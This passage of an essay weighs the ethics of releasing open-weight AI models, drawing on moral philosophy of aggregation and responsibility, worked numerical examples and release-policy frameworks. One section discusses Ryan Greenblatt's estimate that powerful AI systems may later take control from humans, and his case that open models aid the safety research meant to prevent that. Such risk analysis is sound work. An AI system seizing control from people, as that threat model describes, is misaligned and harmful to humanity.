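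Buytaert compares this to the rules for cars and alcohol. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. He also cites Drupal, whose developers aren't responsible if somebody uses it to run a fraudulent website, but are responsible for how they handle reported security flaws.

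His principle works well for a company like Airbnb, which runs open models on its own servers and can limit what they do. It works less well for the schoolboy at home. If he got the file from a friend, he is the distributor, product builder and user, and nobody between the developer and the schoolgirl has both the power and the wish to stop him. The comparison with bars also fails here, because a barman can see that his customer is drunk, while the developer never sees the boy. If responsibility belongs to whoever could still have prevented the harm, much of it falls on the developer at the moment of release. The Dutch judges in the Tornado Cash case reasoned similarly.

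Buytaert accepts this for the worst cases. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, its release could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". He would let a government block a release given clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. By a catastrophe he means mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be.

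But a release is just as irreversible when the harm is smaller, as it was with Stable Diffusion. Buytaert could reply that a government ban is a drastic measure that governments should reserve for catastrophes. That is a good reason to limit what governments may do, but it doesn't show that developers bear little responsibility for lesser harms. Buytaert himself wants developers to answer for their testing and release decisions, so by his own principle a developer can be at fault for a release that the government was right not to block.

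### Ten guilty people and one innocent person

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". He was warning courts to be careful about convicting on circumstantial evidence. Matthew Hale, an earlier English judge, put the number at five and Benjamin Franklin put it at a hundred, but none of the three calculated it.

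It is possible to turn such a ratio into a standard of proof. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is *n* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, that correct verdicts do no harm, and that the probability of guilt is *P*. Convicting is then the better choice if *n*(1 − *P*) is less than *P*, which means that

*P* > *n* / (*n* + 1).

Blackstone's ten gives a threshold of about 91%, Hale's five gives 83%, and Franklin's hundred gives 99%.

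Defenders of the ratio usually argue that a state harms an innocent man by jailing him, but when it frees a guilty man, it only fails to prevent any harm he does next. This is Foot's distinction between harming and failing to help, applied to courts. A simpler reason is that when a court convicts the wrong man for a real crime, the guilty one is probably still free, so a wrongful conviction often involves both mistakes.

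The philosopher Larry Laudan (2011) objected in *The Rules of Trial, Political Morality, and the Costs of Error* that this leaves out future victims. Some of the guilty people whom courts acquit will attack someone else. The choice is then between innocent people whom the courts might wrongly convict and innocent people whom a freed criminal might hurt. A ratio also does not limit the total number of mistakes. Courts that jail ten innocent people and free 100 criminals have the same ratio as courts that jail 1,000 and free 10,000.

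Daniel Epps (2015), a law professor, argued in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* that Blackstone's rule may not even help innocent defendants as a group. If courts convict only when they are very sure, the public will be more confident that every convict is guilty, so the few who are innocent will suffer a worse stigma. Politicians may also respond to acquittals with harsher sentences. Similarly, if developers keep publishing open models despite obvious abuse, governments may respond with crude bans that harm protected users more than a few cautious release decisions would have.

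Applying Blackstone's number directly to a tool assumes that taking it from one protected user is ten times as bad as leaving it with one abuser. Withholding the tool would then be right only if more than 91% of its users were abusers. By this standard, EncroChat should have stayed available if only two-thirds of its French customers were criminals, which is the lower figure. Few people would accept that, because losing an encrypted phone is far less serious than going to prison.

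Laudan's objection is also stronger for tools than for trials. A guilty defendant may never commit another crime, but an abuser by definition uses the tool to hurt people. Those victims are as innocent as the rural doctor, so concern for the innocent doesn't by itself favour her over them.

### Whether protected users have a right to the tool

When a state punishes someone, it singles him out, condemns him and takes away his freedom. A developer that keeps its model hosted does none of this to the doctor. She loses nothing she already had, and she would have no complaint if the developer had never trained the model. Withholding the weights therefore looks like declining to help her, and Ross thought the duty to help was weaker than the duty not to injure.

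Protected users have a stronger case against a government that takes away a tool they already use than against a developer that doesn't provide one, because a right to keep something is different from a right to be given it. The copy of a model on a dissident's laptop is like Victor's car in Woollard's boulder example, because it belongs to her and is protecting her. A government that made her delete it would be harming her, while a developer that didn't publish a better model would only be like someone keeping their own car out of the boulder's path. The American sanctions on Tornado Cash were more like making her delete the copy, because they made it illegal for people to keep using a tool that many had used lawfully.

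A ban on publishing a new model falls somewhere in between. The users don't have the model yet, but the government would be stopping a willing developer from giving it to them, much like turning back a charity's van on its way to a shelter. Such a ban needs a better justification than a developer needs for keeping its own model private.

A few users may have a claim against the developer. Ross thought that a promise creates a special duty to the person who receives it, so a company that promised to publish its weights owes something to the people who relied on that promise. Severe need can also create a duty. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* argues that people must make moderate sacrifices, though not usually large ones, to help others in severe need. A dissident who could go to prison is surely in severe need.

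But that duty concerns sacrifices by the helper, and most of the harm from a release falls on other people. Ross's giver of alms may not steal the money, and likewise a developer may not help the dissident by harming the schoolgirl. The developer can still owe the dissident help that it pays for with its own money. For example, it could spend money on removing sexual and other dangerous material from the training data, then publish a model that is somewhat worse but still lets the dissident work unobserved.

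The developer also shouldn't borrow the criminal courts' standard of proof when deciding what it owes victims. Blackstone wanted near certainty because he was writing about punishment. Barry argues that someone who may have contributed to severe poverty shouldn't wait for proof beyond a reasonable doubt before accepting responsibility, and should prefer to compensate too much rather than too little. For a developer, that would mean taking abuse seriously even when nobody can prove which model the abuser used.

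Of all these arguments, only Blackstone's comes with a number, and it was meant for trials.

| Argument | Whom it favours | What it assumes | Number or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not injuring people is a stricter duty than helping them (Ross) | Third-party victims | Publishing a model is enough like injuring someone | Direction: a harm weight above one |
| A pure benefit can't usually justify harming someone without consent (Shiffrin) | Victims over users with routine needs, but not clearly over users in danger | People can tell a pure benefit from the prevention of harm | Direction |
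| Enabling harm is less serious than doing it and more serious than allowing it (Barry and Øverland) | Developers compared with abusers, and victims compared with people nobody helped | The release made a difference to the harm | An order, without distances |
| A free and deliberate crime relieves the person who made it possible (Hart and Honoré) | Developers, and indirectly protected users | Another person's choice breaks the moral link | All or nothing |
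| Another person's crime is no special excuse (Zimmerman, Blomberg) | Victims | The developer could foresee the abuse and had no sufficient reason to risk it | Direction |
| Responsibility follows control (Buytaert) | Protected users if someone can still prevent abuse after the release, and victims if nobody can | It is clear who could have prevented the harm | Direction, with a two-part test for bans |
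| Ten guilty people should escape before one innocent person suffers (Blackstone) | Protected users | Losing a tool is like being punished | A number, ten, which nobody calculated |
| Guilty people who escape hurt other innocent people (Laudan) | Victims | Those who escape go on to do harm, as abusers of a tool do by definition | Direction: a ratio below Blackstone's |

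## Philosophical arguments about many small benefits and a few grave harms

A harm weight sets how much one person's harm counts against another person's benefit of the same size. But the harms and benefits of an open release are usually very unequal in size. Millions of people may each save a little time, while a few suffer damage that lasts for years. A developer that has chosen its harm weight still has to decide whether enough small benefits can outweigh a grave harm.

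The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known test case in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones works at a television station. Equipment in the transmitter room has fallen on his arm, crushed his hand and started giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, and a huge audience is watching a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but the shocks will continue. Most people think the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

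### Whether small claims add up

Someone who accepts full aggregation adds up every gain and loss, however small, and chooses the option with the best total. If missing 15 minutes of the match is a millionth as bad as an hour of Jones's shocks, Jones has to wait if more than a million people are watching. Many philosophers think this verdict alone refutes full aggregation, because it seems monstrous to leave a man in agony so that other people can watch football.

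Alastair Norcross went further in 1997, arguing that preventing enough headaches could be worth more than a person's life and that people already make similar trade-offs. A lower speed limit would save lives every year, but most people don't want one, largely because slower driving is inconvenient.

A more abstract argument also supports full aggregation. Most people would spare a large number of people from paralysis rather than save one life. They would presumably spare a far larger number from losing a leg rather than spare the first group from paralysis, and so on through milder harms. If each choice is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then preventing enough headaches is better than saving a life. Anyone who would free Jones regardless of the audience's size has to reject one of these choices or deny that "better than" is transitive.

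John Taurek (1977) refused to add up different people's losses. In Philippa Foot's example of a drug that can save either one patient or five, he would toss a coin, because each of the five would lose only their own life. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis making the same point about pain: if two people in a room have toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. Someone who reasons this way compares Jones with each viewer separately and finds that Jones always has the stronger claim.

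The coin toss is hard to accept, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with five swimmers on one and a single swimmer on the other. Most people think she should go to the five. Taurek could reply that the coin gives all six swimmers an equal chance, and that any other rule gives somebody a smaller one. But tossing the coin leads to three deaths on average, compared with one if she goes to the five.

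Scanlon also used to forbid adding up different people's objections, but in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) he calls that a mistake. According to his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He used to compare each person's objection with only the strongest single objection on the other side. He now thinks equal reasons counterbalance one another. Suppose a rescuer can save either four people or three. The reasons of three of the four counterbalance those of the three on the other side. The fourth person's reason is left over, so she can reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the three. The same reasoning works for each of the four. The rescuer should therefore save the four, and the argument reaches this conclusion without treating their deaths as one big loss.

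Scanlon acknowledges that this argument applies only when the harms are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, based on Derek Parfit's work, with slightly unequal harms. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. If claims can never add up, the million should suffer, because the one person would suffer longest. Hardly anyone would choose that, so a believable theory must let some unequal claims add up.

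### Adding only comparable claims

Frances Kamm suggested that some benefits are too small to matter in certain decisions. If a doctor can save only one of two people, and saving one of them would also cure a stranger's sore throat, the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) builds a general rule on similar judgements. Many people would save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a very minor harm, but they would let that person die if they could instead save a large number from being permanently bedridden.

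*On Limited Aggregation* sets out his rule. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would be without it. Her claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. The decision-maker then adds up the strength of the claims that count for each option and chooses the option with the greatest total. In the transmitter room, a viewer's claim is far too weak to count against Jones's, so the size of the audience makes no difference.

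*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* attributes to Voorhoeve one reason for giving a weak claim no weight instead of a little: it would be wrong for someone to prefer saving their own finger to saving another person's life. Likewise, if every viewer ought to give up 15 minutes of football for Jones, it is hard to see how they could be entitled to refuse as a group.

However, the rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose a broken wrist is serious enough to count against being bedridden but not against death. The rule then favours a thousand bedridden people over one dying person, and a hundred million people with broken wrists over the thousand bedridden people. But it favours the dying person over the hundred million. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera, 2017) discusses two problems that this circularity causes and argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve them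 fails.

A defender can answer that the rule still settles whom to help when all three groups need help at once. The broken wrists don't count, because they are competing with a death, and the bedridden people get priority. The drawback is that the choice between two groups can depend on whether a third is present. Without the dying person, the hundred million people with broken wrists would get priority over the bedridden. That is strange, but it follows from the idea that whether a small claim counts depends on which claims it competes with, and many people find it easier to accept than leaving Jones in agony.

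Scanlon now explains his own example in a similar way, but he thinks relevance depends on more than size. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it, so the company should schedule maintenance for a time when few people are watching. But Jones's pain cancels the obligation to each viewer, so no obligations remain to be added up. A developer could reason in the same way about routine users. Their convenience would be a good reason to publish the more convenient of two equally safe models, but it might count for nothing against grave abuse. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of which reasons are relevant, and that deciding this is partly a moral question.

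### Judging before the event or after it

Comparing the speed limit to the transmitter room may be misleading, because the station knows that Jones is the one in pain. Drivers don't know who will die on the road, and most would accept a tiny risk for shorter journeys. A developer usually can't identify its model's future victims either. It has to decide whether to judge a release by everyone's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by how people end up (*ex post*).

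Johann Frick argued in 2015 for judging by prospects. Rüger describes an example of Frick's in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. The third cures 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the government knows.

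To compare the first two vaccines, Rüger scores full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Each child can expect 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose the second. Frick therefore chooses the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will die, because the government can tell each family that it did what was best for their child. With the third vaccine, it couldn't say that to the families of the 1,000 named children, so he prefers the first to the third.

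Someone who judges by how people end up chooses the first vaccine over the other two. At least one child is almost certain to die under the second, and that child loses far more than any child with a paralysed leg.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defended this way of judging in 2013 with the principle in their paper's title, *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* If someone knows she would choose the same option whatever the missing facts turned out to be, she should choose it now. On this view, not knowing which child will die shouldn't make the death more acceptable.

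Rüger makes this persuasive with an example. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them strong and one weak. He will either fire at the weak box and kill the person inside, or fire at the other 25 and leave those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If the boxes are clear and everyone can see who is in the weak one, Frick's theory requires sparing that person, because their loss would be much greater than anyone else's. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each can then expect about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so Frick's theory requires letting him kill whoever is in the weak box. Yet the theory would have required sparing that same person, whoever it was, if the boxes had been clear. It is hard to believe that making the boxes opaque could make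 the killing right.

Those on Frick's side can answer that all 26 hostages would ask for the shot at the weak box if they could speak beforehand. Overruling every one of them for their own sake also seems wrong. Rüger finds this kind of argument very seductive, but he rejects it.

Judging by how people end up seems to forbid almost every useful activity on a large scale. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. If a lost arm always outweighs a traveller's convenience, planes must not fly.

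Endörfer thinks compensation can solve this problem. If $500,000 fully makes up for Jeb's injury, he no longer has a decisive complaint, and flying can continue. But someone who judges only by prospects has no reason to prefer paying $500,000 to each injured person over paying 50 cents to everyone under the flight paths, since both are worth 50 cents per person in advance. Endörfer rightly calls it callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that he has already had his 50 cents.

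### A release with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model will save each of ten million people one hour. Criminals will also use it to blackmail 100 of them, and for each victim the abuse is as bad as losing 10,000 waking hours, or about 20 months. Everyone faces the same risk, and nobody can predict who the victims will be. The example also assumes that a claim counts under Voorhoeve's rule if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it, and that a unit of harm has the same weight as a unit of benefit.

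Under full aggregation, the release gains ten million hours and loses one million, so the developer should publish. But if the model saves each person five minutes instead of an hour, the total gain is only about 833,000 hours and the developer should withhold the model. The developer should also withhold it if the harm weight is above ten.

Someone who refuses to add up different people's claims compares a victim's 10,000 hours with a user's single hour and withholds the model. Voorhoeve's rule gives the same result, even if ten billion users each saved an hour, because one hour is far less than a tenth of 10,000 hours.

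In principle, users could compensate the victims. If every user gave up six minutes' worth of the benefit, the total would be worth a million hours, enough to make up for all 100 victims' losses. But a developer that gives its model away has no simple way to collect this from users, and money may not repair the harm a blackmailer has done.

The release improves everyone's prospects. Each person gains an hour and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10,000 hours, an expected loss of six minutes. Each is therefore 54 minutes better off in expectation, so Frick's theory supports publishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that judging by prospects threatens to collapse into utilitarianism when everyone faces the same risks and benefits. That happens here, since 54 minutes for each of ten million people adds up to nine million hours, the same total that full aggregation gives.

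#### A thousand users with a grave need

Now suppose 1,000 of the ten million users are dissidents whom the model keeps out of prison. Each of them avoids losing 10,000 hours, in addition to saving the hour that everyone else saves.

The total gain rises to 19 million hours, so full aggregation favours publishing even more strongly. The release still improves everyone's prospects.

The bigger change is for those who judge by how people end up. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the dissidents' claims count because they are as strong as the victims', and there are ten times as many of them, so the developer should publish. Scanlon's reasoning also favors publishing, because the reasons of 100 dissidents counterbalance those of the 100 victims, and nothing offsets the reasons of the other 900 dissidents. Taurek would presumably toss a coin, since the gravest loss on each side is the same.

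Under Voorhoeve's rule, the benefits to the other 9,999,000 users don't affect the result, but the result would reverse if there were only 50 dissidents. It also depends on how many dissidents the new release would protect beyond those whom existing models already could. If an older open model would keep 950 of the 1,000 dissidents out of prison just as well, the new release protects only 50, and the developer should withhold it.

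#### Risk that falls on one group

In the last version, there are again no dissidents, and the abuse consists of fake sexual images, with the same number of victims and the same harm to each. Nearly all the children in the Internet Watch Foundation's images were girls, so it is no longer believable that everyone faces an equal risk.

If all 100 victims come from the five million women and girls among the users, each woman or girl has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being abused. She gains an hour and has an expected loss of 12 minutes, so her prospects improve by 48 minutes. The risk is unequal, but Frick's theory still supports publishing.

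The result changes if the abusers mostly target a smaller group. With *m* people at risk, each has an expected loss of

(100 / *m*) × 10,000 = 1,000,000 / *m* hours.

If *m* is below one million, this exceeds the hour she gains. If the victims all come from a group of 100,000 schoolgirls, each girl can expect to lose ten hours and gain one, a net loss of nine hours. Nobody else loses more than one hour if the developer withholds the model, so Frick's theory now supports withholding it.

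The verdict therefore depends on how precisely the developer can describe the people at risk. Five million women and girls have no complaint, but 100,000 of them gain one once someone learns that they are the likely targets. This gives a careless developer a reason not to find out. Frick would excuse ignorance only if the missing information cost too much to obtain. In one version of his vaccine example, the government may go ahead because identifying the doomed children would be very expensive. A developer of image models can't claim that excuse if it could learn who is at risk by reading published reports.

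Full aggregation still gives nine million hours in favour of publishing, because the total doesn't depend on who the victims are. Many people would object to that. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. They expect people to feel quite differently if the victims all belong to one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans, than if they are effectively random.

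One response is to adjust each person's probability of harm before adding them up. Squaring the probabilities makes a risk to 100,000 schoolgirls count as 100 times as bad as the same total risk spread over ten million people, while taking their square roots makes it count as only a tenth as bad. Beckers and colleagues find that people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them, so ordinary judgement doesn't clearly favour either formula. It is probably better to report the risk to each group separately, because a formula would hide a judgement about fairness.

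Judging by prospects can also go wrong in the other direction. If the case also includes one dissident who will certainly go to prison without the model, publishing improves her prospects by more than 10,000 hours and worsens no schoolgirl's by more than nine. A developer that satisfies the strongest claim then has to publish for her sake, even though 100 girls will suffer something just as bad.

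Frick faced the same problem with an example about a mine. Its owners can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety, which would reduce the risk of death from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 on average, and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far. According to Rüger, Frick would let other principles override the theory in such cases, including concern about a much greater loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory doesn't explain very much if other principles have to override it this often.

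### Which facts matter on each view

In the table, both changes start from the original example, and the last column leaves out the single dissident.

| View | What matters most | Original example | With 1,000 dissidents | Risk limited to 100,000 schoolgirls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (Norcross) | The total of all gains and losses | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| No aggregation (Taurek) | The gravest single claim on each side | Withhold | Toss a coin | Withhold |
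| Only comparable claims add up (Voorhoeve) | The number and strength of grave claims on each side | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| Each person's prospects (Frick) | How the risk is spread, and who can be identified in advance | Publish | Publish | Withhold |

Download counts are some of the most plentiful evidence about open models, but they are almost irrelevant on Taurek's and Voorhoeve's views. On Taurek's view, a developer needs to know only how grave the worst loss on each side would be. On Voorhoeve's, it also needs to know how many people would suffer grave harm with the release and how many would without it. The number harmed without the release is especially hard to find because the people in most danger have good reason to hide. For someone who judges by people's prospects, reports on who gets targeted could matter more than millions of extra downloads.

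Under full aggregation, the routine benefits matter most, and they are easy to misestimate. An error of a few minutes in the average time saved could, across all users, outweigh the suffering of every victim in the example. Even someone who thinks very small gains add up therefore has good reason to distrust a release decision that rests on a large number of them.

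## Calculations and rules for deciding on a release

A developer that is willing to add up different people's gains and losses can put most of what it needs to know into one inequality. Let *a* be the abuser share of the tool's users, *b* the average marginal benefit per protected user, *h* the average marginal harm per abuser, and *w* the harm weight. The release passes if

(1 − *a*)*b* > *w* · *a* · *h*.

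Dividing both sides by *ab* gives

*wh* / *b* < (1 − *a*) / *a*.

The left side is the number of protected users whose benefits would offset the harm from one abuser, and the right side is the actual number of protected users per abuser.

### The test applied to Tor

In an average country, 6.7% of Tor users visited onion services, which Jardine and colleagues treated as a sign of probable illicit use. That leaves about 14 protected users for each abuser, so Tor passes if the weighted harm per abuser is less than about 14 times the benefit per protected user. The limit is about 12 times in free countries, where the share was 7.8%, and about 20 times in countries that are not free, where it was 4.8%.

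Suppose Tor is worth ten hours a year to its average protected user. It then passes in the average country if the average abuser does less than about 140 hours of weighted harm a year, or 14 hours of actual harm at a harm weight of ten. Someone who uses Tor to empty a pensioner's bank account surely exceeds both figures, while an adult who buys marijuana for himself may harm nobody else. The average harm depends on how many of the 6.7% are like the thief, and we can't tell that from traffic counts.

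Errors in the abuser share matter less than errors in the estimate of harm per abuser. In the earlier examples, the share ranged from 5.0% to 9.7% after allowing for harmless onion visitors and for abusers on ordinary websites. That range moves the limit only between 19 and 9, while the estimate of harm per abuser could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. We would therefore learn more about whether Tor passes from a good study of its victims than from another year of counting its traffic.

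Someone who thinks that small gains can't outweigh grave harms would leave routine users out of the calculation. Suppose that one Tor user in 100 is in serious danger and that Tor saves each of them the equivalent of 10,000 hours. The benefit to these users alone would offset about 1,500 hours of weighted harm per abuser, ten times as much as the benefit to routine users would. If these invented numbers are roughly right, 1% of Tor's users account for most of its benefit.

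Nobody knows the abuser share for open AI models, but a developer can turn the test round and ask how low it would have to be:

*a* < *b* / (*b* + *wh*).

If the weighted harm per abuser of an image model is 1,000 times the benefit per protected user, the release passes only if fewer than about one user in 1,000 is an abuser.

### When a catastrophe is possible

The test uses averages, so it breaks down if one abuser in millions could do more harm than all the others together. With *N* users, a yearly probability *p* of a catastrophe, and *H* as the harm it would do, the test becomes

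*N*(1 − *a*)*b* > *w*(*Nah* + *pH*).

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has ten million users, 1% of them abusers. Each protected user gains ten hours a year, each abuser causes other people to lose 100 hours a year, and the harm weight is one. The protected users gain 99 million hours a year and the victims lose 10 million, so the release passes easily.

The calculation can also include a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people, each of whom loses 200,000 waking hours, or about 34 years. This adds an expected loss of 200 million hours a year, so the release fails. Lowering the abuser share from 1% to 0.1% improves the total by only about 10 million hours, so the release still fails. If the chance of the epidemic is 0.01% instead, the expected loss is 20 million hours, and the release passes at either share.

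At an abuser share of 1%, the release passes if the yearly chance of an epidemic is below 0.045%, and at 0.1%, it passes if the chance is below 0.049%. Cutting ordinary abuse by nine-tenths therefore offsets an increase in yearly epidemic risk of less than five in 100,000, which is far too small for any study to detect.

The probability still depends heavily on how many people would try to start an epidemic. But there might be three of them among the ten million users, and no survey or traffic count would find them.

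### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from open models

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculates the risk of releasing models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing their weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them all closed behind good safeguards. In most years nobody would die, but in a rare year a pandemic would kill millions.

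Greenblatt says that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that these open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points. He also expects a few events to be much worse than the typical one, and thinks that one well-publicised attack might inspire others. These effects could account for the difference, but he doesn't show the arithmetic.

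At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, the everyday benefits of publishing the weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to GDP. He doubts they are that large, because people could still use the same models through a hosted service. If nothing else mattered, he would consider the release harmful.

Greenblatt reaches a different conclusion because he worries more that extremely powerful AI systems will later take control from humans. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from it and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models let researchers outside the AI companies retrain them in any way they like and study their internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these effects probably reduce the later danger by enough to outweigh the deaths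 from biological weapons.

He doesn't say how large the reduction has to be, but his figures imply a minimum. A fifth of the world's 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion, and 100,000 is about 1/16,000 of that. A year of open release therefore prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces the later danger by more than about 0.006%. This threshold is very low, which helps to explain how someone can accept so many deaths, but it depends on his pessimism. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.02% of humanity instead of 20%, the reduction would have to be about 6%.

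Nobody could measure a 0.006% reduction, or even be sure it isn't an increase. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could also help outsiders make AI more powerful in general, which he thinks is probably bad. If that effect is even slightly larger than the help to safety research, the release leads to deaths on both counts.

He also assumes that governments and companies will handle the later danger badly. If they were likely to handle it well, he says, the deaths would probably not be worth it. He concedes that the benefit would also be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. This matters because a company could provide that access without giving anything to terrorists.

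One reader compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023. At that rate, epidemics would kill 2.36 million people a year today, so 100,000 more deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%. The reader couldn't say whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates based on expert surveys, but they weren't public yet.

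Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used as well as possible, was above the companies' danger thresholds. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which included o3, is some evidence that the chance was lower, but its result was inconclusive.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for releasing such models, which would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he thinks a company that decided to release one on its own would be acting aggressively. He would prefer an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, to decide. But he advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against these releases. His view would change for more capable models, such as ones that speed up AI progress by half or can help develop new biological weapons.

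Most protected users have little effect on this calculation. Benefits to the dissident and the rural doctor count only as part of a GDP figure that Greenblatt considers too small to change the result. Much of the benefit comes from safety researchers, a tiny group.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence is this thin, the decision depends largely on who has to supply it. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, in effect put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says that the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even if someone could predict exactly how well future models will perform. NTIA concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions were warranted nor that they never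 would be. It advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting some of them later.

NTIA suggested watching the best closed models for early warnings, since open models would probably match them within months or years. This works only if the government can act before open models catch up. Most of the estimates that organisations gave NTIA put the delay at six months to a year and a half. For hacking, the delay is now four to seven months, so a government that needs a year to write a rule would be too late.

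Under a proposal that the think tank CFG posted in February 2026, the more convincingly a developer shows that a model is safe, the more openly the developer may publish it. CFG argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because people may already be misusing a released model by the time anyone notices that it has crossed a dangerous threshold. It accepts that some future models might never be safe enough for any level of open access, which would leave most of the world without them.

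Tse and colleagues also start with the developer in their framework, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer may publish a green model's weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays unpublished. An open model enters a more dangerous zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can control it once it is released. The zone also depends on how well society can cope. For example, the same model could become safer to publish after laboratories start checking orders for dangerous DNA.

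Companies that want fewer restrictions would put the burden back on governments. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) describes a joint statement by 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. They concede that open models have "real and distinct risks" but oppose premature restrictions. They argue that relying only on closed models is also risky, because it leaves critical technology to a few companies whose failure would affect everyone, and because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Nvidia isn't neutral, since it sells the chips that people run open models on.

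The argument about defenders is a serious objection to the precautionary rule "Don't publish until you know it's safe," because withholding a model may also be unsafe. A hospital that can't afford a closed model, for example, may be easier to attack without an open one. But the objection is weaker where attackers gain much more than defenders, as they might in biology. It also leaves out the fact that a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a release.

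| Rule | Who has to supply evidence | What happens without it | How it counts benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's monitoring | Those who want restrictions | Developers may publish | Counts only what openness adds, as it does for risks, but gives no totals |
| CFG's tiers | The developer | Access stays limited | Infers economic gains from other open technology, and lets scientific value justify access for vetted researchers |
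| Tse and colleagues' zones | The developer | Release stays limited or stops | Lists many benefits and tells developers to weigh them, but sets the zones by risk |
| The companies' statement | Governments | Developers may publish | Lists competition, control and defence, without figures |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how much protected users gain. A developer could follow CFG's or Tse and colleagues' approach and withhold a model that would have saved far more people than it harmed, because safety decides the outcome regardless of the size of the benefit. NTIA's approach can lead to the opposite error, a harmful release that goes ahead because nobody had time to prove the harm.

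Delaying a release to test it can be worthwhile even when publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 units on average. Suppose also that six months of testing would show which outcome to expect, but would reduce the benefit by one unit. The developer would then publish only if the model was beneficial, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 units. But if the tests can't distinguish the two cases, the developer publishes anyway after six months, and the average falls to 8.55 − 5 = 3.55 units. A rule that requires a delay should therefore specify which test result would change the decision.

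### Partial releases and the users they leave out

A developer can also publish a model gradually, to some people only, or without a dangerous ability. Each option costs different protected users something.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing its potential for misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested it first, then more people got hosted access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. People who can use a hosted model lose very little by the delay. But those with the strongest reasons to want an open model, such as a therapist with confidential notes or a dissident, have to wait until the last stage, and they never get the weights if the tests go badly.

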